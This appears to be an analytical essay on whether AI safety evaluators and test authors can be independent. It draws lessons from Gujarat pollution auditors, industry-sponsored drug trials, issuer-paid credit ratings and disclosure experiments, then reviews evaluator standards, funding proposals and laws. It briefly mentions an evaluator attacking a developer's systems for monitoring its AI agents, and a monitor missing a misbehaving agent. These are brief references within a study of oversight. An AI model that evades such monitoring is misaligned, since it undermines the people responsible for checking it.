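Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat has required highly polluting plants to hire an auditor, who measures their emissions three times a year and reports to the state regulator. The plant chose and paid the auditor. Under the otherwise strict written rules, auditors needed a new certificate every two years, could not audit the same plant more than three years in a row, and could lose their certificate for a false report. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees on average, while a proper audit of a textile plant cost roughly 40,000, so many auditors were probably skipping measurements.

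Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tried out a different system with the regulator's help. They randomly divided 473 plants into two groups for two years. The control group went on hiring its own auditors. For the other 233 plants, the researchers made four changes:

- they assigned each plant an auditor at random;
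- they paid auditors a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees from a central fund;
- they sent engineering colleges to repeat a random 20 per cent of the auditors' readings, unannounced and usually within a couple of weeks;
- in the second year they tied pay to accuracy, so that the most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

Near the end of the trial, the colleges also checked a sample of control plants. The plants' auditors had reported about 84 per cent of readings as within the legal limit, but the colleges found only 56 per cent within it. For suspended particles, an air pollutant, 73 per cent of the auditors' readings were just below the limit (75 to 100 per cent of it), compared with 19 per cent of the colleges'. The colleges would have found the same cluster if plants had been keeping their emissions just under the limit.

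The new system reduced the gap between reported and actual compliance from 28.8 to 5.4 percentage points, or by 81 per cent. Better auditors in the treatment group cannot fully explain the reduction, because audit firms that worked under both systems at the same time reported compliance 18 percentage points less often at the plants with the new rules. The researchers also compared these firms' readings with the colleges', and the estimate was in the same direction but too imprecise to be convincing by itself.

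Plants under the new system also polluted less, by 0.21 standard deviations on average. This result is less certain because a few very dirty control plants account for part of it, and capping the most extreme 1 per cent of readings cuts the estimate to 0.11. The share of readings within the limit hardly changed. The reductions came from the dirtiest plants, which had the most to fear from an honest report. The regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities in over 70 per cent of cases where a plant exceeded the limit more than tenfold, but in under 10 per cent of cases where it exceeded the limit by less than half. Honest reports on AI models may likewise change little if nobody acts on them.

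#### What the trial can't separate

Every plant in the treatment group got all the reforms at once, so the trial cannot show how much each one contributed. Duflo and colleagues had too few plants to test the reforms separately, and they doubted that some would work alone. If a central fund pays auditors but plants still choose them, plants can pick a lenient one. If a regulator only adds re-checks, leniency still helps auditors get rehired. And if auditors are paid more but not re-checked, they can take the money without auditing any better.

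Reported pollution in the treatment group jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations at the start of the second year, when the accuracy bonus began. The bonus probably helped, but the researchers introduced it for all the treatment plants at once, so something else could have changed at the same time. Anyone who proposes pooled payment for AI evaluators can cite the Gujarat experiment as evidence for the whole package, but not for pooling alone.

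The closest AI counterpart to a Gujarat auditor is a third-party evaluator that a developer chooses and pays. For such an evaluator, the trial supports the earlier model, in which random assignment removes the penalty for a harsh report. The trial is much weaker evidence about test-suite authors. The auditors could invent a reading, but the authorities had already decided which pollutants to measure and what the limits were. An author of an AI test makes the equivalent decisions, and re-checks would not correct them.

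The setting was also more favourable in two ways. Around 40 audit firms served hundreds of plants, whereas an evaluator of leading AI models would soon be assigned to the same developer again. Plants that failed to submit an audit also risked closure, while AI developers mostly decide which evaluators to let in. However, re-checks should be easier for AI, because a developer can preserve the exact version of a model that the first evaluator tested, whereas factory emissions change from day to day.

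### Drug trials and their sponsors

The sponsor of a drug trial often helps to design it, so its position is much like that of an AI test's author. Cochrane's *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, last updated in 2017, is the standard review of how sponsorship relates to results. Lundh and four colleagues combined 75 papers in the review. *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science* reports that these papers compared more than 8,000 trials in total.

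| Industry-sponsored studies compared with others | Risk ratio | 95% confidence interval | Papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favourable results on whether the treatment works | 1.27 | 1.17 to 1.37 | 25 |
| Favourable overall conclusions | 1.34 | 1.19 to 1.51 | 29 |
| Favourable results on harms | 1.37 | 0.64 to 2.93 | 4 |
| Conclusions that agree with the results | 0.83 | 0.70 to 0.98 | 6 |
| Low risk of bias from blinding | 1.25 | 1.05 to 1.50 | 13 |

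A risk ratio of 1.27 means that if 50 out of 100 studies without industry sponsorship favoured the treatment, about 64 out of 100 industry-sponsored studies would. The reviewers rated the evidence for this figure as moderate in quality and the evidence on the studies' conclusions as low. The figure for harms is too uncertain to show anything.

The usual measures of a study's quality did not explain the difference. The reviewers found no difference between industry-sponsored studies and others in how they randomised patients, concealed which group the next patient would join, followed patients up or selected outcomes to report. The industry-sponsored studies did better on blinding (hiding who receives which treatment). A reader with a standard checklist would therefore have rated them at least as highly as the others. In Medical Xpress (2017), Lisa Bero, one of the reviewers, complained that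 no standard tool counted industry sponsorship as a risk of bias.

Cochrane concludes that sponsorship "leads to" more favourable results. That is a bit strong, because nobody assigned sponsors to trials at random, and companies may prefer to pay for trials of drugs they already expect to work. This objection is weaker for trials comparing two companies' statins (drugs that lower cholesterol). Those trials tended to favour whichever statin the sponsor made, even though two rival drugs cannot each be better than the other.

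### Comparators, endpoints and margins

If the trials were well run, the sponsor's advantage may have come from what the trials set out to measure. According to Medical Xpress, the reviewers' list of possible routes to that advantage begins with how the question is framed and how the study is designed. An earlier review, *Pharmaceutical industry sponsorship and research outcome and quality* (2003), found that the odds of a favourable outcome were about four times as high in company-funded studies. One explanation it offered was an inappropriate choice of comparator, the treatment against which a trial measures the new drug. For example, a company could compare its drug with too low a dose of a competitor's. AILuminate's reference system has a function similar to a comparator's.

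*Head-to-head randomized trials are mostly industry sponsored* examined trials that compare treatments with each other. Industry funding multiplied the odds of a favourable finding by 2.8, and a non-inferiority or equivalence design multiplied them by 3.2. Of 57 industry-funded trials with such a design, 55 favoured the sponsor.

A non-inferiority trial tests whether a new drug is at most a set margin worse than an existing one. If the existing drug cures 80 per cent of patients and the margin is 10 points, the new drug passes when the trial can rule out a cure rate below 70 per cent. With a margin of 15 points, the trial only has to rule out a rate below 65 per cent, so the drug can pass on results that would fail under the 10-point margin. Lowering the pass mark on an AI test has the same effect. But a pass rate of 55 out of 57 trials is not necessarily a sign of manipulation, because a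 company with a close copy of a proven drug has good reason to expect the copy to work about as well.

Sponsors also choose endpoints, the outcomes a trial measures. A surrogate endpoint is an easier measurement that stands in for the outcome patients care about, as blood pressure does for strokes. It saves time and money, but a drug can improve the surrogate without helping the patient. Company-funded drug trials report favourable results on surrogate endpoints more often than non-profit trials do. An AI model's refusal rate is also a kind of surrogate, because it is easy to count but only loosely related to the harm the model might cause.

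More recent figures suggest that publishing a plan doesn't solve the problem. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* covers 409 industry-sponsored trials. The results favoured the sponsor in 92 per cent of trials funded by industry alone and 80 per cent of those with mixed funding. These percentages probably overstate how often results favour sponsors in general, because the trials were heavily cited and researchers may cite successes more often than failures. Among trials with an available statistical analysis plan, 89 per cent favoured the sponsor, compared with 88 per cent of those without one. A plan can stop a sponsor from changing the endpoint after seeing the data, but the sponsor can still choose a convenient endpoint at the start, and the same would be true of a dated plan for an AI test.

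Trial design in medicine is the closest parallel to the choice of tasks and metrics in AI. A well-run medical trial can still favour its sponsor, and the same is probably true of AI tests. The size of the effect does not carry over, however. Reviewers could measure it in medicine because they had thousands of trials with declared funding, while the Network has run three joint exercises. Medicine also has some endpoints that everyone accepts, such as death, but AI safety has no equally settled measure, which makes it harder to show that an author chose the wrong metric.

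A company usually designs a drug trial around one product that it knows well, whereas many organisations may use an AI test suite for years, on models that did not exist when it was written. This reuse makes it hard for an author to keep favouring one product, especially if competitors can study the tasks. But if the tasks are too easy for every developer's models, each new user will have the same problem.

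### Credit ratings that issuers pay for

Companies that issue bonds commonly pay a rating agency to judge how likely they are to repay, which resembles a developer paying for an evaluation of its own model. Duflo and colleagues summarise two studies of whether such payment affects ratings. In one, Griffin and Tang (2011) compared two teams within the same agency that both judged securities backed by bundles of debt. The surveillance team was more accurate than the more business-oriented ratings team, and the difference between them predicted later downgrades.

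Strobl and Xia (2011) compared ratings of the same companies from two agencies, one paid by issuers and the other by investors. The ratings differed more where the issuer-paid agency plausibly had more business at stake. Because both agencies rated the same companies, the companies' strengths and weaknesses cannot easily explain the difference. Researchers could copy this design in AI by having a developer and a large customer each pay an evaluator to test the same model.

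Becker and Milbourn (2011), in *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?*, found that as Fitch grew into a serious competitor to Moody's and Standard & Poor's, the two older agencies' ratings went up, matched bond yields less closely and became worse at predicting default. The study was observational, so other changes in the market may have contributed. The finding makes sense if issuers choose the agency. An issuer that dislikes its rating can go elsewhere more easily when there are three agencies than when there are two, so a harsh rating is more likely to lose the agency business.

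In 2007 Raymond McDaniel, the chief executive of Moody's, similarly suggested that competition might penalise quality, in a memorandum quoted in *Looking at Credit-Rating Agencies Through a Leegin Lens* (2014). He was not a neutral witness, since Moody's stood to lose business to new competitors. The evidence is also mixed. *Does competition improve sovereign credit rating quality*, a study of ratings of governments, found that competition weakened the tendency to inflate ratings to win market share. One possible reason for the difference is that governments' finances may be easier for outsiders to check than companies' finances.

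More AI evaluators would therefore not guarantee more honest evaluations as long as developers choose their own evaluators, especially since evaluators have so few developers to work for. The parallel does not apply to the institutes in the Network's exercises, because they have no paying clients to lose.

Researchers can eventually tell which of a rating agency's bond ratings were too generous by tracking which bonds default. They can seldom check AI safety evaluations this way, because the harms the tests are meant to detect are often too rare to show whether an evaluator was too generous.

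### Disclosure and biased advice

*The Limits of Transparency* (Loewenstein, Cain and Sah) points out that nearly every policy on conflicts of interest includes disclosure. The hope is that people who know about an adviser's conflict will treat the advice with more caution. *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005) found that disclosure can also make the advice worse.

They recruited 147 students to play a game with six jars of coins. Advisers examined each jar closely and suggested its value. Estimators saw the jar for about ten seconds from about three feet away, read one adviser's suggestion and made a guess. Estimators always earned more for accurate guesses. Some advisers did too, but others earned more when the estimator guessed too high. A note in large bold print told some of the estimators about this conflict. The jars were worth $18.16 on average, and Cain,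 in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, his doctoral thesis of the same title, gives these results for the advisers:

| What earned the adviser more | Average suggestion | Excess over the adviser's own private estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate guesses (disclosed) | $16.48 | Less than $1 |
| High guesses (not disclosed) | $20.16 | $3.32 |
| High guesses (disclosed) | $24.16 | More than $7 |

Disclosure raised the average suggestion by $4, so estimators had to deduct another $4 to be as well off as before, but they deducted less than they should have. The researchers suggest that advisers may have exaggerated more to offset the discount they expected estimators to apply. Advisers may also have felt less guilty about misleading someone who had been warned, an effect the researchers call moral licensing. *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2011) reports follow-up experiments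 that supported both explanations.

People also find it hard to ignore a number once they have seen it. In another experiment that Cain describes, 112 students estimated figures such as the US population after seeing a suggested answer 50 per cent too high or too low. Some learned that the suggestion came from someone who wanted them to answer too high, or too low. The suggestions strongly influenced their answers, and the warnings made no significant difference.

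Later studies differ on how far these results apply outside the laboratory. In *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, Deck and Tracy ran a coin-jar experiment in which advisers had reputations to protect. They too warn that mandatory disclosure can make the problem worse, but add that disclosure may be unnecessary where advisers compete for clients. This is a more favourable view of competition than the credit-rating study supports, perhaps because the clients in the experiment wanted accurate advice, while a bond issuer wants a good rating.

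In *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, Cain and Banker (2020) acknowledge that other experiments have found benefits from disclosure, and that some researchers expect feedback, sanctions and professional norms to limit the harm. They reply that disclosure works best in experiments that make it unrealistically obvious that the adviser is lying. The criticism is fair, although Cain is also defending his own earlier finding.

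Part of this applies to AI testing. A reader who learns that Google helped to fund AILuminate has the same difficulty as the estimators, because the disclosure doesn't indicate how many points to take off a score, if any. It is less clear that disclosure would make test authors more biased, because the advisers were individual students who could easily change a number, whereas test authors have to write tasks that colleagues and critics can inspect. The institutes in the Network also have far more information than a ten-second look at a jar provides. They can read the tasks, rerun them and add their own, so they could use a declared interest to decide what to check rather than guess at a correction.

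## Disclosure, recusal and payment rules for evaluators

Evaluators, researchers and lawmakers have written many rules to keep AI testing independent. Nearly all of these rules apply to organisations that run tests or audit developers, and very few cover organisations that only write the tasks.

### AEF-1, the evaluators' own standard

The AI Evaluator Forum, the group behind the open letter on embedded evaluators, has also published a 19-page standard called AEF-1. It sets minimum conditions for calling an outside evaluation independent. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, a critical blog post, quotes or describes its main rules on conflicts of interest:

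- Control: the developer of the system under test must not have organisational or financial control over the evaluator.
- Disclosure: the evaluator must clearly disclose potential conflicts of interest that are relevant to the evaluation.
- Equity: if a competitor of the developer owns part of the evaluator, the evaluator must disclose the stake.
- Employment: the evaluator must answer whether anyone working on the evaluation also works for the developer or a direct competitor.

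The rule on control excludes some evaluators altogether, but the rules on equity and employment require only disclosure. An evaluator partly owned by the developer's competitor can therefore comply by disclosing that ownership.

The AI Evaluator Forum names METR, SecureBio and the research non-profit Transluce as early adopters of AEF-1. An evaluator's adoption of the standard does not bind the developer. SecureBio got only four days to test OpenAI's Astra, although the voluntary standard in NPR's report, probably AEF-1, calls for at least 20 business days.

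Evaluators wrote AEF-1 for themselves. The AI Evaluator Forum has twelve member organisations, according to *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026), and its chair is head of governance at Transluce. Evaluators know better than anyone how developers pressure them, which is a good reason to let them draft the rules. But they also stand to gain from rules that they already meet and their competitors do not. The open letter's ban on other significant business with developers, for example, may be the right rule, but it requires no change from a donor-funded group like METR and would seem to exclude a consulting firm like Accenture.

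Anthropic, which uses both METR and Accenture, has a different rule. Its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators should not own equity in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. Accenture can plausibly pass because it is too large to rely on any single client to stay in business. Whether METR passes depends on whether its reliance on Anthropic for access counts as operational dependence.

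### Past jobs, future jobs and competitors

AEF-1's question about employment covers only the present. When METR assessed Anthropic in November 2026, ahead of the company's planned stock market listing, one of METR's evaluators was in talks with Anthropic about a job, yet METR correctly answered "No" to the question about simultaneous employment. Bak-Coleman presents this as a loophole, citing METR's own list of disclosures. METR therefore disclosed the talks even though the checklist had no question about them.

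He also gives the example of a researcher who left OpenAI, joined METR and worked on a report that covered OpenAI. He found no mention of the earlier job in that report's checklist. Scientific journals usually ask about the recent past as well as the present. PNAS, for instance, counts any competing interest from the 48 months before submission. AI evaluators could easily adopt a similar window for disclosure, but using it to exclude people would be much harder, because many of those who know how to test leading models have worked for a company that builds them.

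The rule on control also has a gap, because it covers only the developer of the system under test. OpenAI could control an evaluator that assesses Anthropic without breaking the rule. A milder case arose in November 2026, when OpenAI announced the research company Goodfire as one of its embedded assessors. Anthropic had invested in Goodfire in April 2025. If Anthropic still holds the stake, AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose it but would not bar the arrangement. The public record does not show that Anthropic has any control over Goodfire. If the stake has any effect, it would probably make Goodfire harsher on OpenAI.

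Bak-Coleman also describes a hypothetical evaluator who gives his shares in a developer to his sister, is funded by his father's charity and accepts a job offer from the developer during the evaluation. He argues that no specific question in the checklist would reveal any of this. The general duty to disclose relevant conflicts presumably would, but only if the evaluator recognises the conflict and chooses to report it. A direct question is harder to overlook, and a false answer to it is easier to prove. He raises the same complaint about donors, who may hold stakes in AI companies that AEF-1 does not require anyone to disclose. That gap matters for groups that take money from Jaan Tallinn, who led an early investment round in Anthropic.

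### Recusal

Recusal means withdrawing a person or organisation from a decision in which it has an interest. Bak-Coleman describes how two American heart associations do this when they write treatment guidelines. They count a panel member's tie to a company as relevant if the company sells the product under discussion or a competing one. A member with a relevant tie can join the discussion but cannot vote on the recommendations that the tie affects.

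An evaluator negotiating for a job with an AI developer could explain the test results to colleagues and leave the conclusions to them. The same rule would work for people who write tests. A Google engineer could advise on which attacks are realistic without voting on the pass mark. But this requires a formal vote, and the working group behind AILuminate decided by consensus, which a person barred from voting can still influence by joining the discussion.

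Small teams make recusal harder. In March 2026, a single METR employee spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's systems for monitoring its own AI agents. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* calls this the first embedded assessment of a leading developer. If that employee had needed to withdraw, the assessment would have stopped until METR found someone else with the same skills.

### Who controls the report

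A developer can influence a report after testing ends, by asking for cuts or delaying publication. The AI Evaluator Forum's letter therefore demands that evaluators keep full editorial control. Developers could ask for redactions only for a limited time, and only to protect intellectual property, customers' information, privacy, security or public safety. The letter would also limit non-disclosure agreements and let evaluators speak directly to a company's board.

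*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* describes a similar procedure. The evaluator shows the developer the report before publication, the developer may remove narrowly defined kinds of sensitive information, and the evaluator tells readers whether the cuts matter to the conclusions. For example, a developer could remove the name of a vulnerable program, but not the finding that its monitoring had missed a misbehaving agent. Under this procedure, METR's Frontier Risk Report, which did not flag every removal, would have needed a note wherever a missing detail was material. The evaluator would also publish a detailed report at least every quarter, which would make it harder for a developer to hold back a bad result until after a release.

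The paper also proposes that developers give evaluators any information they request or tell them the specific reason for refusing. Both sides would agree on access rights and legal protections before the work starts. The AI Evaluator Forum's letter would also protect evaluators from retaliatory lawsuits and secure their funding after a harsh report. None of these terms requires the developer to invite the evaluator back.

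*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends that assessments run continuously, because models and internal systems change so quickly. But continuous work inside a company creates the long, close relationships that the National Academies committee considered a risk factor for undue influence. The usual remedy is rotation, or replacing the evaluator after a fixed term. Each newcomer then has to learn the company's systems, and rotation may achieve little by itself. Gujarat already limited auditors to three consecutive years at a plant, and they still submitted false reports.

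A cooling-off period is a required gap between two jobs. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* suggests such periods to protect a developer's secrets, presumably by stopping evaluators from taking them straight to a competitor. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends them to keep auditors independent when people move from industry to auditing or back. A one-year gap would have made the job at Anthropic less tempting to METR's evaluator by delaying the reward.

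### Who chooses the auditor and the metrics

An evaluator can depend on a developer even without being paid. Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, note that developers either invite outsiders in or commission and pay them, and control the terms in both cases. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes several rules to weaken that control. Auditors would have to disclose their financial relationships, and standard terms are meant to stop companies from shopping around for a favourable auditor. If every auditor insists on the same access and the same right to publish, a developer cannot find one that asks for less, although it can still look for one known to be lenient.

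The paper also calls for urgent work on other ways to pay auditors, and for a body to audit the auditors. Its model for this body is the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which supervises the firms that audit American listed companies. The new body would be a non-profit whose standards need government approval, and it could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. Disclosure does not remove an auditor's incentive to soften its reports to please a client, but the risk of losing accreditation, and with it all its clients, would counter that incentive.

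These proposals come from people with interests of their own. *Frontier AI Auditing* has contributors from METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and other groups that would benefit from more demand for audits. Its lead author, Miles Brundage, is a former head of policy at OpenAI who now runs AVERI, a research institute on auditing. The Decoder's *Former OpenAI policy chief launches institute for independent AI safety audits* reports that AVERI had raised $7.5 million, partly from employees of leading AI companies. METR refuses donations from such employees. Brundage sees the gifts as a sign that insiders want more accountability. That may well be true, since the employees gain nothing obvious from stricter audits of their employers.

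Few of the proposals deal with who designs the test. *Frontier AI Auditing* does. It would let auditors define the metrics and criteria themselves, not just check results on tests the company has picked. But those auditors may have a product or a cause to promote.

Kalkar and colleagues would divide the choice differently. They write about independent verification organisations, licensed bodies that check whether an AI system meets set requirements. Lawmakers would decide which systems need a check, using criteria such as how severe and reversible the possible harm is. The verification organisation would test against an established framework and would not decide which risks call for regulation. Kalkar and colleagues intend this to guard against evaluators imposing their own view of which dangers matter.

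Kalkar and colleagues offer much less on political and ideological interests than on financial ones. A whole section of their paper covers how to collect, allocate and pay out money, while ideological conflicts appear under further research. Financial interests are easier to remove. A person can sell shares or turn down a grant, but cannot get rid of a belief that biological weapons are a greater danger than biased hiring software. Moving the choice of risks to a legislature makes that choice more accountable, though legislators have ideologies and donors too. Kalkar and colleagues' argument that current plans focus too much on catastrophic risks also reflects a view about which risks matter.

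### A pooled fund

Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes that leading AI companies pay into a common AI Assessment Fund. Philanthropy has filled the funding gap so far, but according to the article it is too unpredictable and too small to support the field. A shared fund would also make evaluators less dependent on a single foundation, in the way that Epoch AI now depends on Coefficient Giving.

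Combining this proposal with the stages that Kalkar and colleagues distinguish for such a fund gives the following sequence:

1. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members build leading AI models, brings the founding companies together and provides the first money.
2. The companies pay into the fund.
3. The fund's managers decide which assessments to pay for.
4. They select qualified evaluators.
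5. They pay the evaluators.

The fourth step matters most for an evaluator's independence, because pooling the money does not help if developers still choose the evaluator. The choice of tests depends most on the third step, because if managers never pay for a certain kind of assessment, the programme in effect excludes that risk.

Voluntary contributions give evaluators another financial reason to avoid harsh reports. Suppose a fund pays out 20 million dollars a year, one developer provides 8 million, and an evaluator receives a tenth of the total. If the developer leaves and every grant shrinks in proportion, the evaluator loses 800,000 dollars. If a harsh report makes the developer 50 percentage points more likely to leave, the evaluator's expected loss is 400,000 dollars, the same as in the earlier example of a direct contract. The other evaluators would lose money too, and might resent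 the one whose report caused the loss. A compulsory levy would solve this problem, but only a government can impose one.

The objection to starting the fund through the Frontier Model Forum is that the companies being assessed would shape it from the beginning. Whoever convenes the founders will probably influence the statutes, the choice of first managers and the definition of a qualified evaluator, and these choices tend to last. Tech Policy Press defends the idea by pointing to the Forum's mandate to advance the science of AI safety and help companies share information. A practical argument for it is that the developers have the money and no public body has offered to collect it. A reasonable compromise would be to take the Forum's money but give it no seat among the managers who select evaluators.

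### Assessment "where appropriate"

The Frontier Model Forum (2025) says its member companies rely mostly on internal teams, which first assess a model's capabilities and then its safeguards. It says outsiders can help at both stages "where appropriate" by confirming a company's results, adding independent methods, or supplying expertise the company lacks.

Developers have sensible reasons to be selective about outside tests, which take time, expose secrets and use up a small supply of experts. A minor update to a model may not justify them, and Kalkar and colleagues accept that internal testing is sometimes enough. But they want lawmakers to set the criteria, while the Frontier Model Forum's members currently decide for themselves. According to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, Anthropic and Google DeepMind promise external evaluation "as appropriate" in their safety policies, and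 OpenAI promises it "when available and feasible". A developer with a worrying model can therefore skip an outside test without breaking its own policy. This discretion is most harmful to confirmation, one of the three purposes in the Frontier Model Forum's report, because a company has least reason to seek a second opinion when it doubts its own result.

### What laws and agreements require

Several laws and one international code now deal with outside evaluation, but they leave developers with most of the choice.

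| Rule | What it requires | Who picks and pays |
|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice for general-purpose AI | Signatories must generally have qualified independent outsiders evaluate their models | Developer arranges it and presumably pays |
| Illinois SB 315 | Large developers must have an independent audit every year from 2028 | Developer hires the auditor |
| California SB 813 | Verification organisations must earn a state designation by 2028 | State decides who qualifies, and the client presumably picks and pays |
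| California AB 1405 | AI auditors must register with the state by 2029 | Client presumably picks and pays |
| White House accord, September 2026 | Signatories pledge to work with an independent auditor or evaluator | Company presumably picks and pays |

The EU's Code of Practice applies to the companies that sign it. Its effect depends largely on what counts as "adequately qualified" and "independent". The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* reports on a workshop that the EU's AI Office held on this question.

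Illinois has the firmest audit requirement, but the audit covers compliance with the law and need not include a new test of the models. For example, a developer must publish how it uses third parties to assess catastrophic risks, and an auditor could confirm that it has done so without judging the quality of the tests.

California regulates the evaluators instead. To earn a designation under SB 813, an organisation must show expertise, independence and documented methods, but developers do not have to use a designated organisation.

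The White House accord is voluntary. NPR lists its signatories as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and NVIDIA, and notes that outside evaluators still have no uniform rules.

These duties fall on developers, evaluators and auditors, so an organisation that only writes a test does not have to declare its interests. California's requirement to document methods comes closest to exposing those interests, because an evaluator that used a test from Meta would have to say so. AEF-1 has the same limitation. An evaluator that runs Meta's test on a Google model can truthfully answer the questions about control, equity and employment without mentioning Meta. Only the general duty to disclose relevant conflicts might cover Meta's interest, if the evaluator thinks of it.

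Connecticut comes closer to separating these roles. Under a pilot programme enacted in May 2026, the state itself can select up to five verification organisations to assess AI systems against risk standards it sets. A federal bill introduced in July 2026 would require organisations licensed by the Department of Commerce to assess large developers every six months. Licensing would keep out unqualified evaluators, but it would not stop a developer from choosing the most lenient licensed one.

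### Can rules prevent capture?

A regulator or evaluator is captured when it comes to serve the industry it is supposed to check. *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right*, by the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), warns that a badly designed assessment system could "do more to protect AI companies than people". CDT, an American civil liberties group, is itself a member of the AI Evaluator Forum. Kalkar and colleagues see the beginnings of capture in evaluation's current dependence on the goodwill of a few companies. They worry that embedding evaluators inside those companies will make people think of evaluation as a service to developers.

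Without accusing anyone of dishonesty, critics can argue that contract renewals favour lenient evaluators. Suppose developers hire 50 strict evaluators and 50 lenient ones, then renew 50 per cent of the strict ones' contracts each year and 90 per cent of the lenient ones'. After three years, about 6 strict evaluators and 36 lenient ones remain. The lenient share has risen from 50 to 85 per cent, even though nobody has changed a report to please a client and all 42 could pass a checklist on ownership and employment.

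A shared background can have a similar effect. Bak-Coleman points out that the same people appear on the boards and staff lists of the AI Evaluator Forum's member organizations, many of which grew with money from effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that has spent heavily on AI safety. For example, one METR board member was also a founding adviser to Transluce. These ties make it less likely that one member will publicly call another's test worthless, though they don't show that the members' findings are wrong.

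In the example of the 100 evaluators, the strict ones disappear only if renewal depends on what they report. Random assignment removes that dependence, and the Gujarat trial is good evidence against the claim that evaluators end up captured whatever the rules. But the trial is not evidence that disclosure rules alone would be enough, and most of AEF-1's rules on conflicts of interest are disclosure rules.

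In an early embedded evaluation, METR spent three weeks at Anthropic and uncovered several previously unknown vulnerabilities. This shows that an evaluator that depends on access can still do useful work, but it is a fairly easy test of independence, since a company usually wants to know about holes in its own security. A finding that should delay a profitable release would be a harder test. Apollo Research, which is also an evaluator, says in *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) that embedded evaluations "may not amount to much" if their findings carry little weight in decisions about development.

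Random assignment cannot correct a bias that every evaluator on the list shares. To address this, the AI Evaluator Forum's letter proposes that each developer embed several organisations with different viewpoints and let them publish their disagreements. This would help if the organisations really differ, but that is doubtful when most of them come from the same circle of donors and former colleagues. A developer that wanted to answer Bak-Coleman's criticism could start by inviting one of the circle's critics.

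## How governments choose, write and check shared tests

In July 2026 the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science completed *Best Practice*, its first guidance for third-party evaluators. *Best Practice* explains how to choose an existing test, run it and find errors in it. It recommends that evaluators define what they want to measure, survey the public benchmarks, and check each candidate for validity (whether it measures what it claims to), difficulty, quality and contamination. It does not cover conflicts of interest, who funds a test, or the evaluator's independence.

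An evaluator could therefore follow every step without recording that a competitor of the tested company wrote the tasks. Evaluators are already supposed to document how each benchmark's authors built and validated it, and that documentation is an obvious place to record such a conflict.

Two pieces of advice may favour authors with money or good connections. The guidance advises evaluators to consider whether others have reported results on the same benchmark, and it points them to the many tests installed with the toolkits Inspect and Moonshot. Both suggestions save time and make results easier to compare. But a company that can afford to promote its test will get it used more often, and two of the Network's members have a stake in those toolkits.

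The guidance is also narrow, covering only existing tests that software can grade, mostly tests of capability. It leaves out how to write a test, how to interpret the results, and tests of safeguards, agents or a model's tendencies. Of the Network's three joint exercises, only the pilot falls clearly within this scope, since the second tested safeguards and the third tested agents. The members say many of their recommendations apply to agents too, and AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) says agents will get particular attention in the next round.

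Some of the recommendations would restrain a biased evaluator, even though the members wrote them for other reasons. For example, the members recommend that evaluators adjust their prompts on 70 to 80 per cent of the items and report the score only on the remaining 20 to 30 per cent, which they have not looked at. This makes it harder to keep changing the prompts until the model gets a convenient score, but it also makes the reported score less precise. On a test of 100 items, a model with a true score of 80 per cent would get a reported score with a standard error of 7 to 9 points.

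Evaluators should also record the settings they discarded and compare judge models with human graders. Preregistration, which means getting the experiments and a draft report approved before the model arrives, would protect the choice of metric. The members call it best practice only in the glossary, and none of their steps requires it.

### The American draft and the Canadian post

The Network built its guidance on NIST AI 800-2, a draft on automated benchmarks from the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* describes the draft's three parts, which cover choosing objectives and benchmarks, running the evaluation, and analysing and reporting the results. NIST says the practices should support validity, transparency and reproducibility, but its description does not mention conflicts of interest or funding.

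A post by the Canadian AI Safety Institute for ISED, Canada's ministry for innovation and industry, comes closer to filling the gap. *What information should AI evaluators share?* lists five things every evaluator should report at a minimum, including potential conflicts of interest "in the production and reporting" of the results. It later describes this item more narrowly, as the evaluator's relationship with the company that developed or deploys the model under test.

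Like AEF-1, that rule leaves out the test's author. The Canadian institute wants evaluators to describe their datasets in detail, including the kinds of tasks, the languages and the date of creation, but it does not ask who wrote the dataset or who paid for it. One more question would fix this. The post is a single member's advice, however, and the Network has not adopted it as a rule.

### Who should write which test

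*Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?*, by Thurnherr, Trager and 13 colleagues (2025), addresses a more basic question than either document and describes four ways to produce a test. The examples in the last column come from other sources.

| Who writes the test | Main advantages | Main drawbacks | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| A public institute | Independence, secrecy, access to classified information | Expensive, does little to build up other evaluators | The US centre's test of whether attackers can hijack agents |
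| An institute with a contractor | Specialist knowledge, easier oversight | Expensive, takes coordination | DualChem, by the US centre and Scale AI |
| An outside group with a grant | Room for experiments, results that others can replicate | Less quality control and public accountability | Cybench |
| An AI company | Expertise, low cost | Conflict of interest, less oversight | Meta's CyberSecEval |

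The third row is too broad for judging conflicts of interest. Thurnherr and colleagues include tests funded by a public body, a foundation or an AI company, so FrontierMath, which OpenAI paid for, belongs in the same row as a government-funded test. They do warn that evaluators who depend on developers for income may produce favourable assessments.

They propose two groups of criteria for choosing between the four. Four criteria concern the risk: the expertise it requires, whether the work involves secret information, how urgent the test is, and how much it matters that the author wants to prevent the harm. The other four concern the method: access to the model, cost, technical skill, and how easily someone else can verify the test. The abstract mentions nine criteria, but the numbered list has only eight. The ninth may be uncertainty about the risk, which appears in their worked examples.

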